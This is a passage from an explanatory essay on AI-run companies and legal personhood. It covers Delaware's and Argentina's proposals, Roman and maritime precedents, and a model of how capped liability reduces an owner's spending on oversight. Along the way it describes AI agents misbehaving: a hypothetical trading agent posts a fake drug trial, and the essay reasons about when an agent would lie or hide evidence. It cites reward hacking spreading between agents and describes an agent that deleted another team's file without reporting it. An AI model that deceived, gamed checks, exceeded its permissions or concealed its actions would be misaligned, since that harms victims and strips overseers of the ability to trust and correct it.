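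Courts probably wouldn't accept this, which would remove the member's protection almost every time the agent broke a law. The exception applies when the member *used* the AIC to engage in the violation, which suggests that the member itself had to be behind it. By contrast, the clause on business outside the stated purpose covers a member that "caused or allowed" the business, and it takes into account what the member should have known. The drafters could have written the fraud clause the same way but didn't.

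On this narrower reading, the definition still matters for members who give bad instructions. If the investor, acting for the holding company, told the agent to spread rumors about companies it was betting against, she couldn't protect the holding company from liability by saying she thought this was legal. If she told it only to make money and never checked how, the presumptions would help the shareholders win against the AIC but not against its owner.

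### The case for Delaware's draft

Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business and that the law should adapt. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the draft, told a June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. According to Spotlight Delaware, Callahan said that no clear party is accountable when such agents cause harm, and that "technology companies will operate regardless". An AIC would give victims a defendant with a registered address, a named member and a required amount of cash, whereas an ordinary Delaware LLC must provide only the address.

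A related argument is that founders whom Delaware turns away would go elsewhere. The Marshall Islands and the Bahamas already register DAOs, and Delaware could not inspect the logs of a company formed there or suspend it.

Supporters also want evidence before they write a permanent law. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said the state should test AICs "instead of just trying it out for the first time". The committee would have to publish a final report on the results within six months of the last test.

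All three arguments are weaker because the AIC is optional. An owner who wants to avoid capital requirements, inspections and a public record of membership can put an agent in an ordinary LLC, as the investor did. The firms most likely to apply are those that need an exemption from some regulation, or that are careful enough not to mind supervision. The AIC would then identify the defendants whom victims could already find most easily, and the trial would show how agents behave under unusually responsible owners. Its results could still help in designing logs or capital rules, but they would reveal little about the owners the public has most reason to worry about.

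### Money and influence in Delaware

Critics can point to Delaware's financial interest. Fees and taxes from more than 2 million companies bring the state over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, which would be paid before its other debts if it became insolvent. It would take 20,000 AICs to add 1 percent to the $2 billion, so a substantial gain would depend on a permanent law rather than the trial.

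The interest matters mainly because the draft gives the Secretary so much control. She would review applications, chair the committee, set the minimum capital and decide on suspensions. Seven of the committee's ten voting members would be the Secretary or people she or the governor can remove at will. A low capital minimum would attract more companies and bring in more fees, while the losses would fall on people like the drug maker's shareholders, many of whom would live in other states.

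Nay, who presented the AIC together with Patibanda-Sanchez, founded Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for legal and compliance work. Norm Ai could gain customers if AI-run businesses have to show regulators that they obey the law. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Nay had argued for legal entities as a way to control AI years earlier. Spotlight Delaware found it unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. It also reported that the investor Mark Cuban posted in April that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency, and that Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!"

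Zeberkiewicz said that AICs could do anything a company can do. When asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it did but said he didn't believe a company would do that in practice. The draft excludes only banking, so it would be up to the committee to reject such an application.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on October 26 to request documents about the AIC. Spotlight Delaware expects the bill to be introduced in 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber of the Delaware legislature because it would impose a new tax.

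### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress its bill on May 29, 2026, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would replace the companies act of 1972, and AI-run companies are a small part of it. The government published the text that month as the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), which covers these companies mainly in Article 14. A company of any type would count as "automated" if it does business through AI agents or other autonomous software and needs no human workers for its ordinary operations. It would have to declare this in its bylaws and put "Automatizada" in its name.

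President Javier Milei calls these "non-human corporations". PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) summarizes his case from a *Financial Times* article. Milei argues that when AI systems use their own judgment in unpredictable environments, limited liability is a precondition for their existence. He compares the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. He also cites a US case in which a court found, as in the Lido case, that a DAO could be treated as a general partnership. That risk is a good reason to offer DAOs a legal form, but a weaker reason for Article 14, because the bill's limited liability comes from the ordinary company types, and an owner could put an agent inside one of those without declaring anything.

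Milei says human shareholders would be optional. Under the published bill, an ordinary company would need at least one shareholder, but the shareholder need not be human. Article 1 requires "one or more persons" to contribute to the company, and a person can be another company, even one that has only one shareholder itself. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes companies "with no shareholders at all", which the bill doesn't support for ordinary companies. The bill also bans hidden partners and people who lend their names to conceal them, and makes both liable without limit, so the investor would risk her whole $5 million if she paid a stranger to pose as the shareholder.

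The bill also requires a simplified stock company, a flexible form for businesses of any size, to have at least one human legal representative, who is named in the public registry. But the representative may do no more than carry out what the management body decides, and the bill lets shareholders design that body largely as they like. The representative is liable only for intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the bylaws or instructions. A representative who signed whatever the agent produced without reading it might not be liable if they were only careless.

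The bill treats DAOs as a separate type of company with stricter rules. Their administrators must be human, and so must the promoter, the person who sets the DAO up. Stanciuc describes the promoter as answering "without limit" for the DAO's obligations at formation. This may give the promoter a strong incentive to be careful, but only until the DAO is properly registered, when it takes over those obligations and the promoter is free of them. If the agent posted its false reports a week after registration, the promoter would not owe the drug maker's shareholders anything in that role. A DAO must also dissolve if it permanently loses access to its own code through no fault of its members, though dissolving the company may not stop the code from running.

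### Who pays and who can intervene in Argentina

An automated company is liable with its own assets for the harm its agents cause. Shareholders risk only what they have promised to contribute, and they can generally set the capital at any amount. The investor's company might therefore have far less than $250,000 to compensate its victims. But Article 14 doesn't rule out claims against others, and the bill keeps shareholders personally liable for acts in which they took part, in proportion to their involvement and knowledge.

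Courts could also disregard the company if someone used it to break the law or defeat the rights of others, and victims wouldn't have to prove an intent to defraud. On paper, this is more generous to victims than Delaware's exceptions, although the bill requires courts to apply it restrictively. Under a separate rule, shareholders of a company whose main and continuing business is criminal owe all its debts unless they can prove good faith, but one afternoon of false posts would not trigger that rule.

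Argentina's bill would give its registries almost none of the broad discretion that Delaware's Secretary of State would have. The registries could not issue any rule that restricts what the bill allows or adds conditions to it, so a registry worried about trading agents couldn't require a shutdown plan or more capital. The bill's general provisions and Article 14 don't require anyone to log what an agent does or give any official the power to suspend it.

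Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports that senators questioned the minister of deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, and two other officials about the bill on June 24. Critics raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The hearing ended without a committee report, and the chair called a recess and planned more technical meetings.

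Opposition grew over the following months. La Nación's *Milei celebró que hablaran de él en The Economist* (2026) reports that the president proudly shared an *Economist* article that attacked the plan. In late September, experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) warned that it would turn the country into a laboratory of artificial impunity. A resolution in the Senado de Corrientes, a provincial senate, asks for changes to clauses that may intrude on the powers of the provinces. Another bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación), also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title includes "human responsibility".

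| | Delaware AIC in the sandbox | Argentine automated company | Argentine DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be human | The member's representative | The legal representative, in a simplified stock company | The administrators and the promoter |
| Who pays for harm | The AIC, and its member if an exception applies | The company, and its shareholders if a court disregards it | The DAO, and the promoter for obligations before registration |
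| Capital required | A minimum that the Secretary of State has yet to set | Whatever the shareholders choose, as a general rule | No fixed minimum in the general rules |
| Who can stop the agent | The member, the Secretary of State or a court | Whoever manages the company, or a court if its main business is criminal | The administrators, if the code lets them |

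## What does it take to be a legal person, and can software qualify?

Neither Delaware nor Argentina would make an AI agent itself a legal person, but a legislature could. Software wouldn't have to be conscious to qualify, because lawmakers and courts already treat companies, cities and, for some purposes, ships as persons. It is harder to say what would make a software person behave well, or who would have a reason to watch it.

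### A bundle of capacities

The usual definition of a legal person, as a holder of rights and duties, comes from a 1909 book by the American legal scholar John Chipman Gray. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) started from this definition and added that the rights and duties vary with the entity. They usually include owning property, suing and being sued. A company can do all of these, but it can't vote or go to prison.

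In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) calls definitions like Gray's the Orthodox View and finds that they misclassify familiar cases. In 2014 a New York court denied personhood to a chimpanzee because it couldn't bear legal duties. By that test, a newborn wouldn't be a person either. A test that requires only rights is too broad, because laws against cruelty arguably give animals rights, but US courts don't treat animals as persons.

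*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) summarizes Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, which treats personhood as a cluster of "incidents", none of which is necessary or sufficient. Passive incidents protect their holder, for example by letting it own property or by forbidding others to own it. Active incidents let the holder make contracts and sue, or make it legally responsible for what it does. A baby has mostly passive incidents. Enslaved people in the United States had duties with almost none of the protections. In an 1859 case, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a law against stealing mail, so the court could punish her, although she remained someone's property.

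| | Owns property | Makes contracts | Sues | Answers lawsuits | Faces punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young child | Yes | Rarely | Through a guardian | Rarely | No |
| Slave in ancient Rome | No | Yes, at the master's risk | No | No, creditors sue the master | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fines, but not prison |
| Ship | No | No | No | Yes | Seizure and sale |
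| AI agent today | No | Only for its user | No | No | No |

A legislature could change the bottom row one column at a time. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) uses the Bundle Theory to analyze one such arrangement, partial legal capacity, which comes from German civil law. Some combinations would be pointless. If the drug maker's shareholders could sue the agent but the agent couldn't own anything, they could win the case but would collect nothing.

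### The Roman peculium

Roman law gave enslaved people a limited capacity to trade and gave their masters a form of limited liability. A master could give an enslaved person a *peculium*, a fund of money or goods to do business with. The master still owned the fund, but the enslaved person could make deals with it, and an unpaid creditor could generally sue the master only for what the fund was worth.

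Suppose a Roman lets an enslaved man named Felix trade with a fund of 5,000 sesterces. Felix buys wine on credit for 8,000, and it turns to vinegar. Felix also owes his master 1,000, which the master may deduct from the fund first. The wine merchant therefore collects only 4,000 of the 8,000 owed and cannot claim the master's house or land.

The master still owed the full 8,000 if he had authorized the purchase, or if he had put Felix in charge of a wine shop and the purchase was part of its business. The cap thus protected a master best when he had little to do with the trading. If the owner of an AI agent could lose a similar cap by supervising it, she too would have a reason not to supervise it.

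These rules applied to contracts. When a slave injured a stranger, the master could pay damages or hand the slave over to the victim, but he had to pay if he knew about the wrong and could have prevented it. Handing over a slave was a loss to the master, but the investor might lose nothing by handing over an AI agent, because she could give the shareholders a copy of the software and keep using the original.

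The comparison has moral and practical limits. Enslaved people could suffer, and Roman law let masters own them, beat them and take back the fund. A modern lawmaker can borrow the rule about debts without excusing slavery, but the rule is not evidence of what anyone owes AI systems. Felix also had his own reasons to trade carefully, since a master could punish him for losses or let him buy his freedom with his savings. The Roman experience is therefore weak evidence of how software would behave with a similar fund.

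### Suing a ship

In maritime law, a victim can sue the ship itself through an action *in rem* ("against a thing"). Solum notes that a court can even find the ship "guilty". In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain that the law allows this because ships can do enormous damage and their owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, not because anyone believes ships are conscious.

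Suppose a freighter worth $3 million rams a pier, causing $5 million in damage, and nobody can trace the people behind the company that owns it. The port asks a court to arrest the ship, which means an officer takes custody of it. If no owner comes forward, the court sells the ship and the port can collect up to $3 million from the sale.

After a shipowner loses the ship, the port can still sue the owner personally if it can find them. A claim for damage can also follow the ship through a sale, so later buyers are exposed too. US law often lets owners cap their personal liability at the ship's value after the accident, but they lose the cap if the cause was within their "privity or knowledge". Courts read that phrase to include problems that a reasonable inspection would have found, so owners can't keep the cap simply by failing to look for problems. This makes the shipping rule a better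 model for overseeing AI agents than the Roman rule on contracts.

The peculium limited what a creditor could claim from the master, whereas an action against a ship gives the victim another way to collect and does not by itself release the owner. A law that let people sue AI agents could follow either model.

### Can a penalty deter software?

Solum remarks that a law could make a tree liable for damage from a falling branch. The law couldn't change the tree's behavior, but it would give somebody a reason to have the tree trimmed. Penalties on companies also work through people. A fine costs the shareholders money, the board may dismiss the manager responsible, and an executive who committed a crime may go to prison. Scott Caravello asks in *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, whether people would be satisfied if a company simply shut down the AI agent responsible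 and replaced it with a new one.

The objection to making software a legal person is that it has no salary, career or freedom to lose. Solum considered a version of this objection in a thought experiment about an AI trustee that invests money for a family and pays out the income. The AI would have no money of its own to compensate the family for a mistake, but Solum suggested it could buy insurance, perhaps for less than a human trustee would pay.

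But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing. Solum dealt with this by assuming this particular program couldn't steal or commit fraud. He conceded in a footnote that a more capable AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, such as trading on inside information from other AIs. The investor's agent, which invented a failed drug trial, is much closer to that AI.

Kurki's *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) replies that an AI that pursues a goal and understands the law could treat penalties as setbacks to that goal. The threat of being switched off could deter it even if it felt no fear, as long as it recognized that it could not reach its goal afterwards. If it needs money and computing power, a court could also deter it by threatening to take them away. Arbel and colleagues rely on a similar incentive in their proposal for A-corps.

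The reply makes sense, but the size of the threat depends on how much the agent has to lose. Suppose the false reports would add $400,000 to the $250,000 in the account, and a court would take everything if it caught the agent. Honest trading would leave the balance at $250,000, while lying would leave either $650,000 or nothing. An agent that cares only about the expected balance will lie unless the chance of losing everything is above about 62 percent (400,000 divided by 650,000). If the account held $2 million, the threshold would fall to about 17 percent. The shareholders' losses affect the calculation only through what a court can take.

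Shutting the agent down would add to the penalty only if the agent's goal depended on running for longer. A lawsuit next year would do little to deter an agent instructed to make as much money as possible by Friday. By the time the shareholders win, the owner may have replaced the model anyway. An agent whose goal does depend on running for longer has a reason to obey the law, but it also has a reason to hide the evidence if it breaks the law.

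A penalty against the investor's LLC still affects a person, because the investor loses her $250,000. If the agent were a legal person and owned that money outright, the same penalty might cost no human anything. Deterrence would then depend entirely on how the agent weighed the penalty, unless the law also held someone else liable.

### Personhood as a shield and as a tool

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use synthetic persons as liability shields, a concern Liebman summarizes as powerful human interests exploiting the new status. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) warns that developers and the companies in control could blame a legally recognized AI, and so have less reason to design, test and supervise it carefully. Baeyaert would allow limited recognition of AI systems only if humans kept the ultimate liability.

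*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) highlights a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that treats AI personhood as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability, and asks who bears the cost when an AI entity causes harm. Because a new entity costs almost nothing to create, an owner could divide one business among many entities with little money in each. For example, the investor could split her $250,000 evenly among ten software persons, and the victims of any one of them could then claim only $25,000.

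Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, are more optimistic about personhood as a tool. They would ask which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to give an AI, rather than what an AI really is. Communities have split up property rights, for example by letting someone use a piece of land but not sell it. Splitting up the rights and responsibilities of personhood in the same way could produce "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning an AI that courts can penalize but that can't vote.

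Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it harms someone, and the victim can't find a human to sue. They suggest that a court could treat the agent like a ship, seizing its operating capital or "arresting" its software. Under that approach, if the investor had died and left her agent trading on its own account, the drug maker's shareholders could at least claim the $250,000.

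Arresting software would be harder than arresting a ship, which has to enter a port eventually. An agent can move money within seconds and run on servers in several countries. Leibo and colleagues recognize part of this problem and say the agent must be "addressable", so that people can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. This could mean registering it with an authority or giving it a cryptographic identity. Registration would work best for agents whose owners cooperate, and those owners are also the easiest to sue directly.

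Their case is therefore strongest for agents that have no owner. If an owner exists, lawmakers have to decide whether the agent's liability adds to the owner's, which would give victims another source of money, or replaces it, which would create the shield that Bryson and her coauthors feared.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) instead distinguish natural persons from corporate persons. A state creates companies and can lawfully dissolve them, but it only recognizes natural persons, such as humans, and can't abolish their personhood. Alexander and Simon conclude that an AI-run company raises no special conflict between rights and safety, because the state already has the equivalent of an off-switch. They think the difficult questions concern future AI systems that might qualify as natural persons, but argue that even then US law would permit a reversible shutdown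 that preserved the system.

This answers one objection to liability wrappers, that giving an agent a company would give it a right to continue existing. But dissolving the investor's LLC wouldn't switch off the program, and someone could open an account for it under another company's name. Dissolution also comes after the harm, so it would do more to stop an agent's next fraud than to compensate the shareholders for the first.

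### Europe's electronic persons

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider several ways to deal with harm caused by robots. One was a special legal status that might eventually make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Kurki, who quotes the text, notes that an AI would have to be able to own property before it could be liable for damages. In the quoted passage, Parliament didn't say where the robots would get their money, or whether their makers and owners would remain liable.

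Experts in AI and robotics objected in an open letter to the Commission, which Banaś dates to April 5, 2018. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that a company was a poor model for an electronic person because it has humans who represent and direct it. The first argument is much less convincing now that AI agents can run small businesses. The second is still relevant because penalties on a company normally work through the humans behind it, and an electronic person may not have any.

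The Commission never proposed the new status. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they caused nearly always resulted from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The EU instead adopted the AI Act, which puts duties on people and companies that develop and use AI systems.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue those people and companies. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, which Baeyaert attributes to disagreement among member states and industry resistance. A revised product liability directive does cover software, and EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. Europe has therefore kept responsibility with humans and companies but has not adopted a general liability law for AI.

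### State bans on AI personhood

Some US states have gone further and banned AI personhood. Idaho was first, with a 2022 law that also covers nonhuman animals, the environment and inanimate objects. In 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI and a similar list of other things, including the weather. In 2026 Tennessee changed its general definition of a person to exclude AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine, according to Paul, Weiss.

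Liebman reports that the Idaho sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the agriculture industry had brought her the issue because it worried about rights for farm animals. AI agents running companies were not the main concern. When a committee asked for examples of harm elsewhere, Nichols described a planned robot brothel in Texas and an orangutan that had arrived in Florida with personhood status.

Nichols's first bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" without exception, wording that arguably covered humans and companies. Within a week she replaced it with a version that specified nonhuman animals and protected existing legal entities. The final law expressly does not revoke the legal personhood of any corporation or other business entity that Idaho recognized before July 1, 2022.

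These bans probably don't affect the investor's LLC, because the company is the legal person. An Idaho court could enforce the ban against the agent and still let the company own the brokerage account. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge who hosts the Paul, Weiss podcast with Caravello, similarly suggests that an AI might obtain legal personhood indirectly by acting through a company whose only asset is the AI model. She doubts that the Idaho law is "ironclad".

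Idaho's exception could be read to protect only companies that existed before July 2022, or to protect every type of company that the state recognized by then. A court would probably choose the broader reading, since otherwise thousands of ordinary new companies might lose a protection that lawmakers meant them to have. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI. The conflict would be sharpest for Bayern's zero-member LLC, because a judge might decide that recognizing the company as a person amounted to recognizing the software as one.

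An Ohio bill would reach further into company law by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. In June 2026, Paul, Weiss described the bill as stalled in committee. If it passed, the investor would need a human manager. She could hire one to approve whatever trades the agent selected, though the manager might have a reason to read them first.

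The Ohio bill would also make the owner or user who directed an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. But the owner and user of the investor's agent could be the LLC itself rather than a human. Unless the law also reached the people behind the company, the drug maker's shareholders might still collect only $250,000.

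## How does capped liability change what an owner spends on oversight?

An owner who can lose at most $250,000 has less reason to prevent a $2 million fraud than one who would have to pay for all of it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed it with a model in which people who might cause an accident choose how much care to take. He pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The same kind of model can roughly estimate how much oversight the investor would buy with and without her LLC.

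### The investor's choice

Let *x* be the amount the investor spends on oversight in a year, and *p(x)* the chance that the agent commits the fraud anyway. *H* is the harm, $2 million, and *A* is what the LLC owns, $250,000. If the fraud happens, she loses *H* or *A*, whichever is smaller. An investor who cares only about her average costs therefore chooses *x* to minimize

x + p(x) · min(H, A)

The amount of oversight spending, x, that is best for everyone together, including the shareholders, minimizes x + p(x) · H, where p(x) is the probability of harm and H is the size of the harm. The amount that is best for the owner is the same only if the LLC can pay for all the harm.

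Assume p(x) = 0.10 · e^(−x/20,000). This formula is invented, but its shape is plausible. Without oversight, the chance of fraud is 10 percent a year, and every $13,900 spent on oversight halves the remaining chance.

The first dollar of oversight lowers the chance of fraud by five in a million. Without the LLC, the investor would owe the full $2 million if fraud occurred, so that dollar saves her $10 on average. She keeps spending until one more dollar would save her only a dollar, at about $46,100, when the chance of fraud is 1 percent.

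The LLC limits the owner's loss to the $250,000 it holds, so her first dollar of oversight reduces her expected loss by only $1.25. She stops spending at about $4,500, which leaves an 8 percent chance of fraud. If the LLC held $200,000, the first dollar would save her exactly one dollar, so at or below that amount she would spend nothing. If it held A dollars, with A between $200,000 and $2 million, she would spend 20,000 · ln(A/200,000) dollars.

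| Most the owner can lose | She spends on oversight | Chance of fraud | Average harm per year | Oversight plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $46,100 | 1% | $20,000 | $66,100 |
| $1 million | $32,200 | 2% | $40,000 | $72,200 |
| $500,000 | $18,300 | 4% | $80,000 | $98,300 |
| $250,000 | $4,500 | 8% | $160,000 | $164,500 |
| $200,000 or less | $0 | 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 |

A cap of $1 million adds only about $6,000 to the total cost in the last column. Lowering the cap from $500,000 to $250,000 adds about $66,000. A wrapper therefore doesn't need enough money to cover the worst case for its owner to take reasonable care, but if it holds very little money, she has almost no reason to.

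The investor has good reason to stop at $4,500. Cutting the chance of fraud to 1 percent would cost her another $41,600 and save her only $17,500 on average. It would save the shareholders $122,500, but they have no way to pay her for it.

Shavell showed that a cap also affects whether people take up a risky activity. Without the LLC, the agent costs the investor an average of $66,100 a year in oversight and damages, so she would run it only if she expected to earn more than that. With the LLC, it costs her $24,500. If she expected the agent to earn $50,000 a year, she would run it only because of the LLC, and it would cause an average of $140,000 a year in uncompensated losses.

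All of this assumes that the LLC owes damages whenever the agent commits fraud. If the shareholders instead had to prove carelessness, and a court considered $46,100 of oversight reasonable, an owner who spent that much would owe nothing. Shavell found that such a rule gives owners a sharper incentive, because the last dollar of care removes the liability. Any owner with at least about $736,000 at stake would spend the full $46,100, whereas an owner with $736,000 at stake would spend only $26,100 under automatic liability. But the investor would still spend $4,500, since being careless costs her $24,500 and being careful costs $46,100. The sharper incentive also depends on courts being able to decide what counts as reasonable oversight of a trading agent, which they have had little practice doing.

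### What the model leaves out

The investor may have more to lose than the money in the account. If the LLC also had a business that would earn her another $300,000, a fraud that destroyed it would cost her $550,000. She would then spend about $20,200 on oversight, and the chance of fraud would fall to 3.6 percent. She has this extra incentive only if losing the LLC also means losing the business. If she could open a new LLC the next week and give its account to the same agent, she would lose little besides the cash.

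Reputation works in a similar way. A fund manager whose clients know her name has a strong reason to prevent a scandal, but that reason is much weaker for an investor who formed her LLC in a state that doesn't require LLCs to disclose their owners.

Criminal law can punish people who have no money to lose. Shavell noted that the threat of prison may make such people careful, although imprisonment is expensive for society. But fraud usually requires knowledge and intent, so the investor has a good reason not to order the agent to spread rumors. She has less reason to check whether it is doing so, and might even prefer not to know.

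The model also treats all accidents as the same size, but most are small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated about 79 percent of them negligible or minor, and 3.4 percent severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, and people choose what to post, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave, but they suggest that a company could pay for the damage from most incidents.

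The risk of small accidents gives the investor a reason to spend more on oversight, because the cap doesn't protect her from those losses. Suppose that, without oversight, her agent also had a 50 percent chance each year of causing a $20,000 loss that the LLC would have to pay, and oversight reduced both risks at the same rate. She would then spend about $11,200 on oversight instead of $4,500. But many precautions reduce only one of these risks. A limit on the size of each payment would prevent some expensive typing errors but wouldn't prevent a fake drug trial.

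A cap can also make owners *more* careful. Shavell's model treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce the money available to victims. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) examined how the results depend on that assumption. If the LLC pays for oversight from its own account, the shareholders can't collect that money if the fraud happens anyway, so the shareholders in effect pay part of the cost. T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this subsidy can lead an owner with limited assets to take too much care.

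The subsidy is small in the investor's case because fraud is unlikely. It would raise her spending from $4,500 to about $5,600. It would raise spending above the ideal $46,100 only in an LLC that held slightly more than $2 million, and by about $200 at most. Beard's effect matters more for activities where accidents are common.

### Splitting the business

Now suppose the investor divides her business among ten LLCs with $25,000 each, all using the same agent and covered by one set of precautions. Assume that the overall chance of a fraud is unchanged and that it would come from only one of the ten accounts. The fraud would still cost the shareholders $2 million, because the damage from a false report doesn't depend on the size of the account behind it.

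The investor has still put in $250,000 in total, but it is now split among ten companies, so a fraud costs her only $25,000. The first dollar of oversight would save her 12.5 cents, so she buys none. The chance of fraud rises from 8 to 10 percent. Unless a court treats the ten companies as one, the victims collect 1.25 cents for each dollar they lost, instead of 12.5.

Using ten LLCs instead of one cuts the owner's annual cost of oversight and expected damages from $24,500 to $2,500. Even if each company had to pay the $1,000 annual tax in Delaware's draft bill, the nine extra companies would add only $9,000 in tax, less than the $22,000 she saves.

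A legislature could respond by requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of capital. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can improve care but can also keep out people with little money whose activities would be worthwhile. A minimum may also be too low to stop the investor from avoiding oversight by splitting her capital. If it were $100,000 per company, she couldn't afford ten companies, but she could still form two with $125,000 each. She would then spend nothing on oversight, because each company would hold less than the $200,000 at which she starts to spend anything.

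Zucca makes this argument in general form in a paper on AI personhood. According to the abstract that Solum published, capital requirements for each entity lose their effect when new entities are this cheap. Zucca finds that entities keep most of the liability shield even when each combines a few units of activity.

Ordinary firms can also split into several companies, but each new company usually needs managers and staff, whereas a software agent can run the tenth company as easily as the first.

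### One model in many companies

The example assumed that fraud would involve only one of the ten accounts. If all ten agents started lying on the same day, the investor would lose the whole $250,000. If she expected that, she would spend the same $4,500 on oversight as she did with one LLC. Splitting therefore protects her best against failures that happen separately, but agents built on the same model may well fail together.

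Shared failures are much harder to deal with when the companies have different owners. Suppose 1,000 unrelated people each put $250,000 into a separate LLC that runs one agent, and all the agents use a model with the same hidden defect. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that something triggers the defect and every agent commits a $2 million fraud. The average harm is $20 million a year.

If the frauds happened separately, about ten a year, a common fund could pay for them by collecting $20,000 a year from each LLC. A shared defect would cost nothing in most years and then $2 billion at once. The fund would collect $20 million a year, so it would need a century to save that much. This is what Zucca means by saying that shared models defeat the pooling of risk.

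The owners can't do much about the defect, because they didn't build the model. They could pay for a better one, but each stands to lose only $250,000, so removing the defect is worth $2,500 a year to each of them and $2.5 million to all of them together. Suppose the developer could remove it by spending $5 million a year on extra testing. The testing would be worthwhile for society, which would avoid $20 million of harm on average, but the owners would pay at most $2.5 million for it.

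Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives are decisive, and that under current liability rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause. In the example, the LLCs can pay $250 million of the $2 billion, which leaves a shortfall of $1.75 billion. If the law made the developer pay 5 percent of the shortfall, the extra testing would save it an average of $875,000 a year. Even with another $2.5 million from its customers, the developer would lose money on the testing.

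The 5 percent comes from Zucca's comparison with securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells the right to collect on them. Lenders that expect to sell a loan have less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it, so regulators require them to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. In Zucca's comparison, the model developer is the lender, the LLC owners are the investors who take the first losses, and the victims are the senior investors, who lose money only after the others have lost theirs. But unlike the drug maker's shareholders, senior investors agree to buy, and they can study the loans and demand a better price.

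Zucca argues that efficient care requires developers to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers can't pay. In the example, a developer that had to pay 30 percent of the shortfall would save $5.25 million a year by removing the defect, so it would do the testing. But it would stop looking for further defects even though another dollar of testing would still save victims more than three dollars.

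If outsiders can't observe a developer's safety work, Zucca would make the developer liable for the full harm, presumably because customers won't pay extra for safety they can't see. The $250,000 that each owner could lose would then no longer affect what the developer earns.

Capital rules borrowed from insurance may not help with rare disasters. Under one common standard, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of years. If regulators applied this standard to the developer, and the annual chance of the shared failure were 0.4 percent, the developer wouldn't need to hold any capital against that failure. Reducing the chance to 0.1 percent would prevent an average of $6 million of harm a year, but it wouldn't lower the developer's capital requirement. Zucca warns that such solvency rules can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

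Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents on tasks where they could cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. Thirty-four percent of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat they had seen.

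These agents solved set problems and shared their work, which is quite different from competing in a market. But if trading agents that read each other's posts behave similarly, one owner's neglect would make other people's agents more dangerous. The careless owner's LLC would probably pay for very little of that harm, since victims would have trouble tracing it to that owner.

### What oversight can buy

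The formula for *p(x)* assumes that money spent on oversight works. How well it works in practice depends on the precaution.

The investor's first decision about care is which model to use. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

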